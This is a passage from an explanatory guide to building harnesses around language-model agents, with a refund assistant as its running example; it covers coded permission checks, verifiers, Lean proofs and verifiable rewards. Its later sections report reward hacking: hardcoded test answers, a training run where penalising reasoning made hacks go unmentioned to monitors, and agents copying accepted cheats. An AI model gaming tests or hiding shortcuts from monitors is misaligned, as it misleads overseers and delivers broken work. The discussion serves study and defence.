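| The model stops answering questions outside the tool's function | Ask questions that don't need the tool, with it available and removed, and count correct answers | Tell the model that tools don't limit what it may answer, then retest questions that need the tool |
| Right answers turn wrong after a tool call | Compare results question by question, and subtract the reversals between two runs without the tool | Let the model reconsider with tools off, or withhold the tool where it breaks more answers than it repairs |
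| The answer is right but the reasoning is weaker | Compare explanations for questions the model gets right both ways | Ask for a full derivation, or train on pairs with the same answer and different reasoning |
| Search replaces good knowledge | Compare answers with and without search, and include questions that search can't answer | Limit search to facts that are new, private or obscure, and have the model plan before it searches |
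| The model keeps outdated knowledge | Ask about facts that changed after its training | Put the full source in the prompt instead of a short extract |
| The model accepts false results or follows instructions in them | Return false results and harmless test instructions through the tool | Check important facts against a second source, and enforce limits in code |

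## Writing the program that runs the model

The $100 refund limit works only if the harness sits between the model and the payment system. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, mostly for coding agents. The harnesses range from about 100 lines to over a million, but nearly all run a version of the same short loop.

### The main loop

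For the refund assistant, the loop could look like this:

```
handle(message):
    record(message)
    repeat up to 12 times:
        if cost_so_far > $0.50: return hand_to_staff()
        context = instructions + order_facts + shorten(history)
        output = call_model(context)
        record(output)
        action = parse(output)
        if action is malformed:
            record("Invalid format: " + reason)
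            continue
        if action is a reply: return send(action)
        permission = check(action)
        if permission is "ask": permission = wait_for_staff(action)
        if permission is "deny":
            record("Refused: " + reason)
            continue
        record(execute(action))
    return hand_to_staff()
```

For the broken $94.10 order, the first pass is the order lookup. On the second pass, the model proposes a refund of $94.10, which is under the limit, so the harness pays it. On the third pass, the model writes a reply and the loop ends. The harness adds everything it records to the history, which the model receives on the next pass. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes much the same cycle in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

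The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Mini-SWE-Agent, has little more than this loop and a single tool that runs commands. Its reported scores on a standard coding benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although the models and dates differ. Much of the extra code in the larger systems handles safety, error recovery and cost.

### Memory and shortened histories

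The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to rebuild the context for each one. It also has to save any information that later conversations will need. The open-source agent Hermes loads two small text files, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, at the start of each session and keeps older conversations in a searchable database. OpenAI's Codex uses a second agent to pick out and organise notes from past sessions. Google's Gemini CLI also has an agent that proposes additions, but they take effect only after the user reviews them. Review seems worthwhile for a shop, because a wrong note such as "this customer gets free returns" would affect every later conversation.

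Long conversations eventually outgrow the context window, the maximum input a model accepts. Most harnesses then replace the history with a model-written summary, which developers call compaction. Writing a fresh summary of the full history for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that, with Claude Fable 5, reading 800,000 tokens would cost $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary would cost another $5 and take about 26 minutes. Harnesses therefore keep using the old summary, and later summarise it along with whatever has happened since. If the first summary omits a detail, the model no longer receives it, even though the full history is still on disk.

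Tirmazi and colleagues tested how much a summary can lose. They put 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and specified that they would later ask only whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. A long list of separate items is probably close to the worst case for a written summary, and most conversations have a gist that a summary preserves better.

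But a refund conversation contains details that a paraphrase can ruin, such as order numbers, amounts and the customer's agreement to accept a gift card. The harness should store these as data and insert them unchanged on every pass, as the loop does with `order_facts`. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, similarly puts the user's earlier messages back beside the summary after compaction, so that the original request isn't lost.

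### Valid output formats

The parsing step fails if the model writes "Sure, here is the refund:" where the program expects structured data. The harness can reject the output and ask again, or the program that generates the text can prevent the error through constrained decoding. Before each token, that program works out which tokens could continue a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest:

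new P(t) = P(t) / (total probability of the valid tokens), for each valid token t

Suppose a field must contain "approve", "decline" or "escalate", each of which is one token. The model gives them probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, and the remaining 20% goes to other words. The program excludes those other words and rescales the three probabilities to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. One version of Codex's file-editing tool uses a formal grammar to restrict output in this way.

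Constrained decoding guarantees the form of the output but not its content, and it can hide uncertainty. If the three valid words had a total probability of only 2%, the program would still pick one, and the result would look as certain as any other. The format should therefore include an option such as "unsure".

The length limit can also cut off the model's output. If a program tries to repair an incomplete tool call, the result may look valid but lack its last items. Pi, another open-source coding agent, therefore does not run any tool call from a message that was cut off.

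### The refund limit in code

A sentence in the prompt such as "Never refund more than $100" changes the probabilities of the tokens the model writes. The customer's messages change them too, and a persuasive customer may outweigh the rule. The `check` step in the loop works differently:

```
check(action):
    if action is an order lookup: return "allow"
    if action is a refund:
        order = database.get(action.order_id)
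        if order.customer is not this_customer: return "deny"
        if action.amount > order.paid - order.refunded: return "deny"
        if order.refunded + action.amount > 100: return "ask"
        return "allow"
    return "deny"
```

These comparisons don't use the customer's wording. The program reads the amounts already paid and refunded from the database, because the model may have copied them wrongly. The limit applies to the total refunded on the order, since otherwise two refunds of $60 would both pass. The last line rejects any kind of action the programmers did not foresee. These checks work only if the model has no other route to the payment system. It could bypass them if it also had a tool for running arbitrary commands on a computer that stores the payment password.

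Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 versions of eight harnesses and found that developers were moving behavioural rules from prompts into configuration. Mistral Vibe, for example, has a planning mode in which the model should change no file except its plan. This used to depend on the prompt, but the harness now blocks writing to any other file until the user has reviewed the plan.

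The prompt should still mention the limit, or the model will keep proposing refunds that the harness refuses. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler (2026) distinguishes guides, which steer an agent before it acts, from sensors, which check what it did and help it correct itself. She argues that an agent with only sensors keeps repeating its mistakes, while one with only guides never finds out whether the rules worked. The refusal message in the loop is a sensor. Like a tool's error message, it should include the next step, for example "This order has $40 left under the limit. Offer that, or ask staff to approve more."

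### Approval by a person

When the check returns "ask", the loop pauses until a staff member decides. The harness should show that person the order record as well as the model's explanation, which may be wrong. It should also save the exact action and run the saved version after approval, because the amount could change if the model wrote the refund again.

Approval takes time, so builders have to choose where to require it. If each of the shop's 50 daily requests above $100 takes two minutes to review, staff spend 100 minutes a day on them. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but create more work, and people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them.

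Coding agents have several ways to reduce the number of approval requests. Gemini CLI has four modes: one only reads, one asks about each action, one asks only about riskier actions such as commands, and one runs everything without asking. OpenCode, an open-source agent, lets a user permanently approve a narrow type of command. Approving one `git commit`, which saves a version of the code, covers later commits but not every `git` command. Codex can have a second model review requests that would otherwise go to the user. If that review times out or returns malformed output, the harness refuses the action.

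### Retries and spending limits

Some failures, such as a lost connection, are temporary, and the harness can try again. Others, such as an order number with a missing digit, need new information, so the harness should return the error to the model. Pi retries automatically only if the error matches one of about 40 patterns that indicate a temporary fault.

Catching errors at each step matters because errors compound. If each step of a ten-step task succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If code detects and repairs four in five of those errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the task succeeds about 98% of the time (0.998¹⁰).

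A bad check can undo much of this gain. If the code also ruins 0.5% of the steps that were right, the success rate is only about 93%. The example assumes that the remaining errors are spread evenly. If code can check the amount and the order number but not whether the shoes are worn, most of the remaining errors will be about the shoes.

A model can also repeat the same failing call until somebody stops it. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user after three. A limit on steps or spending also catches loops in which the calls differ slightly. Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation calls a budget "a good default for production agents". The shop's limit of $0.50 per request would cap spending at about $500 on a day with 1,000 requests, plus the cost of any call that crosses the limit. When a request reaches the limit, the harness should pass the record to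 staff so the customer doesn't have to start again.

### A fixed workflow or an agent

In the main loop, the model chooses the next step, which makes the system an agent. In a fixed workflow, code chooses it and calls the model only for particular jobs:

```
number = extract_order_number(message)        # model
order  = lookup(number)                       # code
reason = classify(message)                    # model
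amount = refund_due(order, reason)            # code
if amount > 100: hand_to_staff()              # code
else: pay(order, amount)                      # code
      send(draft_reply(order, amount))        # model
```

Here the model never chooses the amount and can't skip looking up the order. The workflow is also much easier to test, since it has only two paths. An agent that picks one of four tools at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million.

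The workflow fails when a request doesn't match one of its branches. A customer might write about two orders at once, or want an exchange for one item and a refund for another. An agent can look up both orders and ask a question, while the workflow would need a new branch for each case. The shop could use the workflow for ordinary refunds and send other requests to an agent that has the same `check` step.

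Fixed workflows can do well even on fairly open tasks. Barbaste and colleagues cite Agentless, an earlier system that repaired software by always finding the fault first, then writing a fix, then testing it. It was competitive with agents on a benchmark of real software faults. Most of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* had also set the sequence of tasks in advance.

### DeepSeek Harness and what builders write

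Few builders need to write all this from scratch. On 13 August 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made DeepSeek Harness open source, and by October the harness had a desktop app. DeepSeek describes its design as "everything is a plugin". A plugin is a component that builders can add or replace without changing the rest, and here plugins supply the models, the tools, the storage and even the loop.

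noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), an analysis of the code three days after its release, counts 56 services, of which the documentation marks 26 as points for extension and 29 as core. The core includes the session log, the list of agents, and the machinery that registers and runs tools. The connection to the model is an extension point, so a builder can switch suppliers. The agent loop is one entry in a configuration file. A shop could in principle replace it with a fixed workflow and keep everything else.

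The log would be especially useful to the shop. It holds everything the model receives, including system prompts, tool results and any text the harness inserts, and the software only adds to it. If the assistant offered the wrong refund, staff could see whether the price was missing from the context or the model had failed to use it. They could also replay the session.

DeepSeek Harness includes a launcher that can restrict which files and network connections a process may use, but builders have to configure it. As of August, the documentation described no system for signing or approving plugins. A plugin that runs payment checks needs as much review as code the shop writes itself.

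Many builders seem to add to an existing harness instead of writing one. Zaninotto (2026) audited 246 open-source repositories related to coding agents in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, and classes only ten of the 28 with the most GitHub stars as standalone agents. Most of the others are collections, for example of reusable instructions, or single components such as a memory store. Twelve of the 28 were less than nine months old. Zaninotto also cites a test in which switching harnesses changed the same model's success rate by 20 points.

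Galster and co-authors studied how developers configure coding agents and found that files of instructions for the model are the most common mechanism and often the only one in a repository. Even "skills", packages that can include programs, mostly contain static instructions. These developers therefore rely mainly on what Böckeler calls guides. Many software projects already have tests that catch some of a coding agent's mistakes, but the shop has to write its own tests for a refund assistant.

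### AutoHarness: a model that writes its own checks

In a chess competition between language models, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. Programmers could write a rule checker for chess, but they would need another for each new game. In the Google DeepMind study *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the checkers itself.

For each game, the model wrote two Python functions, one to propose a move and one to check whether a move was legal. The training program ran the code in ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps, and stopped a run when the code made an illegal move or crashed. It then gave the model up to five of the failures with their error messages, and the model revised the code. The model revised both functions if the second had accepted an illegal move, but only the first if the second had correctly rejected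 the move.

The program kept many versions of the code in a tree and chose which to revise next by Thompson sampling, a method that mostly picks promising versions but sometimes tries others. The search ended when every move was legal or time ran out. The search took an average of 14.5 rounds on the 32 games that the researchers later used for full matches, and 64 rounds on chess.

The researchers used 145 text games, including chess, checkers and Sudoku, and removed any list of legal moves from the game's output. In new test runs of 1,000 steps, with ten random starts per game, every move was legal in all 145 games, though the code itself had apparently proposed these moves. In actual play, the model proposed a move, the code checked it, and the model tried again with a warning if the code rejected it. On 16 one-player games, between 96.6% and 100% of moves were then legal, so the paper's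 summary that the harness "prevents all illegal moves" is slightly too strong. The share of legal moves rose most in a peg-jumping puzzle, from 68.0% to 98.3%.

Fewer illegal moves also meant better results. On 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. For the one-player games, the researchers also had Flash search for a program that could play the whole game without a language model. Each version of the program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the game's reward from 0 to 1. The search took 89.4 rounds on average.

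| Player | Average reward on 16 one-player games |
|---|---|
| Player written wholly in code | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with generated checker | 0.745 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 |

The code player cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. However, its lead over GPT-5.2 with high reasoning is fragile. The code player did better on three games, worse on five and tied on eight, and GPT-5.2 would have had the higher average without the peg-jumping puzzle. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times at this setting. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is much clearer.

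The method worked because the games have exact rules and the game program reports illegal moves immediately, so the model could easily test its code on thousands of moves. The researchers left out nine games in which players communicate in free text, the ones most like customer service. The shop could use the same approach for the exact part of its policy by testing generated checks against invented orders with known answers. It couldn't learn this way whether an apology was adequate or an exception was fair, because no program checks for either.

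### How hand-written rules fail

A coded rule gives the same result every time, even when that result is wrong. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer". Ars Technica reported that the same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's service for developers, which suggests the block was in the program around the model and not in the model's weights. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company removed the block on that name.

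Other names stayed blocked for longer. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The filter was a quick way to stop ChatGPT repeating the falsehood, which is hard to train out reliably. But it also stopped ChatGPT answering harmless questions about anyone else with the same name, and it let outsiders interrupt ChatGPT's summary of a web page by including a blocked name in the page.

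Filters on wording can also miss paraphrases. A check that blocks outgoing messages containing "full refund" would let through "you'll have all your money back by Friday". Hermes, which blocks dangerous computer commands, first undoes common disguises such as extra quotation marks, then compares the command with 47 patterns. This helps because commands have a strict grammar, but ordinary language has too many paraphrases to list. The shop should check the action itself wherever it can, by comparing the amount at payment, and use a model to review promises in the text.

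Generated code can contain unstated assumptions too. When the AutoHarness code for Minesweeper has to guess, it assumes the board has ten mines. A refund rule could similarly assume all prices are in dollars. In Codex, a rule can include examples that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests them whenever it loads the rule. The shop could test its refund rule the same way, with a $100 refund, a $101 refund and two $60 refunds on one order.

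Retries can hide a fault. Suppose 99% of a model's calls succeed on the first attempt, and an update lowers this to 80%. If the harness makes up to three attempts and they are independent, 99.2% of calls still succeed (1 − 0.2³), so staff may notice only a larger bill. The harness should record every attempt, and staff should monitor the first-attempt success rate.

If the connection fails after the harness sends a refund, the harness can't determine whether the payment went through, and retrying may pay the customer twice. The usual solution is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment system ignore any request whose number it has already processed.

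## Using programs to check the model's work

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone with a calculator can immediately confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A checker is a program that uses this difference by accepting or rejecting the model's output. When the model is in use, a checker can block answers that fail before they reach the customer. During training, it can supply the reward, which makes the model more likely to write answers that pass.

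### Propose, check and revise

Suppose the shop wants a model to write `refund_due`, the function that calculates refunds in the fixed workflow. Its staff collect 30 old orders with the correct refund for each, and the harness runs a loop:

1. The model writes a version of the function.
2. The harness runs that version on the old orders.
3. If any result is wrong, the harness adds an error message to the context, such as "Order 40718823: expected 94.10, got 84.10".
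4. The model revises the function, and the loop repeats until every test passes or the harness reaches its limit on attempts.

The error message makes this more efficient than starting over each time, since a gap of exactly $10 may help the model find the item it left out. AutoHarness used much the same loop to write its rule checkers for games.

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the requirement is a set of exact conditions, a solver can search all the cases within a stated range. Suppose the function refunds the price of the item plus the delivery charge, and none of the 30 old orders had an earlier refund. The shop could use a solver to look for an order where total refunds would exceed the amount paid. The solver might find an order with a $40 item and $5 delivery, where the shop has already refunded the delivery. The function would refund another $45, for a total of $50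 on a $45 payment. The shop can then give the model this counterexample as the next error message.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) generalised the loop. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and several outside critics check it. For a delivery schedule, one critic might check that no driver is in two places at once, and another that the cost stays within budget. The harness turns their objections into a new prompt. The model can also translate its plan into a format the critics can read, help users complete a vague request, and help experts write the rules that the critics apply. The model never certifies its own plan, and *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) likewise recommends leaving both the objections and the final approval to the outside verifier.

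The paper's title describes the models of 2024, and current ones plan much better. The design is still useful because even a good planner makes mistakes, and a sound critic catches them whatever their cause. However, the loop can't guarantee that the model will ever propose a plan that passes.

### How a checker's mistakes add up

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right and attempts are independent, 20 attempts include at least one right answer about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.988). The checker then has to pick it out. Suppose the checker passes every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, then

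share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f(1 − p))

If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem with a 20% success rate, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. A checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%) will accept the 200 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. At a 2% success rate, the same checker accepts 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% are right. The share falls because the model produces many more wrong answers for each right one on the harder problem.

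| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a right answer in 20 attempts | Accepted answers that are right, f = 5% | Accepted answers that are right, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 33% | 29% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 4% | 67% |

Extra attempts can even do harm if the model cannot solve a problem at all. The best outcome then is that the checker rejects everything and the request goes to a person. If the checker passes 5% of wrong answers (f = 5%), the chance that at least one gets through rises from 5% with one attempt to 64% with 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). This is another reason for the harness to record every attempt, since an answer that passed on the nineteenth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

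As with AI judges, a second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A fully independent one that also passes 5% of wrong answers would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 29% to 89%, but a second set of tests by the same programmer would raise it less. The share also falls if the checker rejects right answers. At the 20% success rate, rejecting half of them would lower it from 83% to 71%.

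### Proof checkers and what they guarantee

For mathematics, f can be very close to zero. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language for exact definitions, statements and proofs. It comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. This short theorem is about refunds in whole dollars:

```lean
theorem balance (paid refunded : Nat) (h : refunded ≤ paid) :
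    refunded + (paid - refunded) = paid :=
  Nat.add_sub_of_le h
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. For any two whole numbers `paid` and `refunded`, if `refunded` is no larger than `paid` (the condition labelled `h`), the refund so far plus the remainder equals the payment. The last line proves this by applying a fact from Lean's library. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that the proof establishes exactly this statement. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it.

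Lean marks the step where a proof fails. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) includes an unfinished proof that no fraction squares to 2. Lean underlines in red the line that should show that the numerator and denominator have no common factor. A model can use such an error message as it would a failed test.

The condition `h` is necessary because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 10 − 15 is 0. This convention can also make a valid proof misleading. Suppose the shop wants a proof that the balance left on an order, `paid - refunded`, never falls below zero. Lean accepts a one-line proof, since no natural number is below zero. The theorem is true, but the shop could still refund $150 on a $100 order. A checker guarantees only what somebody formally stated, so a person who understands the purpose has to read the statement.

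The harness also has to check that the proof is complete. Lean allows `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof and gives only a warning. A model could also add the hard part as an assumption instead of proving it. Both are easy to detect automatically, but someone has to write the check.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) applies the propose-and-check loop to single steps of a proof. The network receives the statement still to be proved and proposes a next step. Lean applies the step and returns either what remains to be proved or an error. A search program explores many sequences of steps, spending most of its time on those the network rates as promising. When the search completes a proof, the training program adjusts the network to make similar steps more likely, so Lean serves as both a filter and a source of rewards.

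To get enough practice problems, the developers had another model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, in many different versions. Some translations were wrong but still usable for practice, because Lean checks a proof against the statement as written. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand, since a proof of the wrong statement would not have solved the original problem. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on those before trying the original again.

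AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for programs instead of proofs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. The harness then picks some earlier versions and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model proposes changes, the scoring function runs the new program, and the harness stores the result. A graded score lets the search build on small improvements, whereas a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish better failing programs from worse ones.

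AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra. AlphaEvolve suits problems for which somebody can write a function to score proposed solutions, and its results are only as good as that function.

### Checked proofs in 2026

Newer systems run general language models in similar loops and work on whole research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested one on two papers about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system translated and proved all seven target theorems in about 27,000 lines of Lean, with no `sorry`. Each input included the paper and a separate file with the exact statements to prove. The separate file matters because a model allowed to edit the statements could make them easier to prove.

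Somebody still has to write these statements correctly. *LEAP* (2026), which describes another proving system, thanks four people for putting its competition problems into Lean and the Formal Conjectures project for its Erdős problems. The human work has largely moved from checking proofs to checking statements, which are much shorter.

The largest results have come from OpenAI, which released 722 papers with new results by an internal model on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The release included Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. It also included figures on how many problems the model had attempted, which readers need to apply the arithmetic above to the unchecked papers.

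On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was formalised in Lean a day later. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents this proof with two other results. In November, OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a claim about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, also passed Lean's check, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported.

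A release in early December shows why readers should look at the exact statement that was checked. OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof that this counterexample exists, which is enough to settle the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spaces, which the Lean proof does not cover.

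Some leading users of Lean worry about formalizing mathematics too fast. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One risk is a wrong definition in a shared library. Lean would still accept theorems proved using that definition, but they would not mean what readers thought.

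### Rewards from a checker

With a verifiable reward, a program replaces the reward model and decides whether the response is correct. Lambert illustrates the difference with two prompts. One asks for an explanation of the economic concept of opportunity cost, which has to be clear and complete but has no single right version. The other asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, which is 77. A few lines of code can find the final answer in the response and give 1 point for 77 and 0 for anything else. For programming problems, the checking program runs a set of tests on the response and usually gives the point only if all of them pass.

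According to Lambert, the first models to use this kind of training successfully were OpenAI's o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025. R1 was the turning point for the rest of the field because DeepSeek published the weights and described the method. It trained one version, R1-Zero, without worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer and a simple format. DeepSeek reported that accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training, and that the model's written reasoning grew much longer even though the reward did not depend on length.

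DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, the variant of PPO that compares several attempts at the same problem. PPO normally needs an extra network to estimate how well the model should do on each prompt, but GRPO uses the average reward across the attempts instead. To calculate an attempt's advantage, GRPO subtracts this average from the attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, as in Lin and Xu's experiment.

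Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and a rare success or failure has the largest effect. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If seven of the eight are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about +0.4 and the wrong one about −2.6.

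Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes an unnecessary step, training makes that step more likely too, at least until enough other attempts succeed without it.

Verifiable rewards also let developers train for longer. Developers usually fit a reward model in a single pass through the comparisons, but Lambert reports that training with verifiable rewards can go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. The model writes new attempts on each pass, and their rewards stay accurate if the checker is sound. This repetition can turn a method that the base model used only occasionally into its normal one.

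The two kinds of reward also go wrong differently. A reward model learns from labellers' preferences, so its errors tend to be gradual, such as slightly higher scores for longer or more agreeable replies. A program such as a test suite doesn't reward flattery, but it gives the full reward to a bad answer if the fault is something it doesn't measure.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward by a route its designers did not intend. In the shop's example, the model could write this:

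```python
def refund_due(order, reason):
    if order.id == 40718823: return 94.10
    if order.id == 40718907: return 31.50
    # ... and so on for all 30 test orders
```

The function passes every test but fails on the next real order. The shop wanted correct refunds on all orders, but the tests cover only 30, so the model could pass them without writing code that works for other orders. The error messages made this easier by including the expected amounts. A simple precaution is to show the model only some of the tests and accept its code only if it also passes the hidden ones.

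Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than in a filter, because rewarding it makes similar answers more likely later. The table of accepted answers also applies to training, because accepted answers earn the reward. Hard problems are therefore the riskiest to train on. At a 2% success rate with f at 5%, 71% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

Lambert writes that models trained on mathematics and code are robust to over-optimisation, and gives this as the reason most developers don't use a reward model in those domains. That seems right for a sum with one correct answer, but is less convincing for code, where the reward depends on how thorough the tests are.

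In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) studied models that can see a measure of their own success, such as a balance or a dashboard. They found that reinforcement learning could make a model pursue the displayed number at the expense of the real task, and that this habit could spread to areas where the model had not trained. So the shop should probably not put a running customer-satisfaction score into its assistant's context.

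### Google's misapplied penalty

Subtracting points when the model's written reasoning shows signs of a shortcut is an obvious but risky remedy. A Google training run that accidentally applied such a penalty shows the danger. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

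These percentages give a rough estimate of how many hacks a monitor would have missed. Suppose a batch of work contained 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them not mentioned in the reasoning. If hacks increased by 26%, the same amount of work would contain 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned hacks would have increased about fourfold, while the number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80.

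The penalty mostly lowered the model's score for writing about shortcuts rather than for taking them, so the model learned to avoid losing points by writing about them less. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. However, the run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

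*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This keeps the reasoning useful as a warning. If a warning reveals a gap in the tests, developers can fix it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also pick up a hack from each other without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

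Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether the automatic tests had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from agents learning how code gets accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents with an empty record cheated when told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Four of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated without being told this.

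Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents from copying it. In one experiment, a second model reviewed the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 also cheated. They had seen working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. In another experiment, adding a line reporting that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

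Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. Three rounds after the first cheat, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without. Once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

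Cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The rates also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An honest agent could never pass the task, whereas most real test suites have a correct solution. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an accepted cheat spreads than of how often this happens in real work.

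Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The propose-and-check loop has a related weakness, because it keeps failed attempts in the context for the model to learn from, and these can include cheats. If several agents share that history, the harness could remove rejected cheats and keep only the error messages. Vaid suggests testing whether this stops cheating from spreading between agents, but has not yet done so.

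### What no program can check

A request never includes everything the person wants. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of asking a friend to get coffee. The friend won't bring a bag of raw beans or take a cup from a stranger, although nobody ruled these out. Schneier and Raghavan point out that the major benchmarks measure what AI can do, and none measures how far its actions are from what people meant. A checker is incomplete in the same way as a request, because its author can only write down the conditions that came to mind.

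For some work, nobody can write down enough conditions for a program to check. A program can check that a refund follows the shop's policy but not that the policy is a good one. Even in mathematics, a proof that passes Lean may leave people with little understanding of why the result is true. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but says that accepting them is basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the proof.

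The limits of checking may also affect which abilities improve fastest. Developers can use a checker to train the model and then to filter its answers. Without one, they have to rely on human judgements or on other models, which are slower or less reliable. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, so they may overstate how close that automation is.

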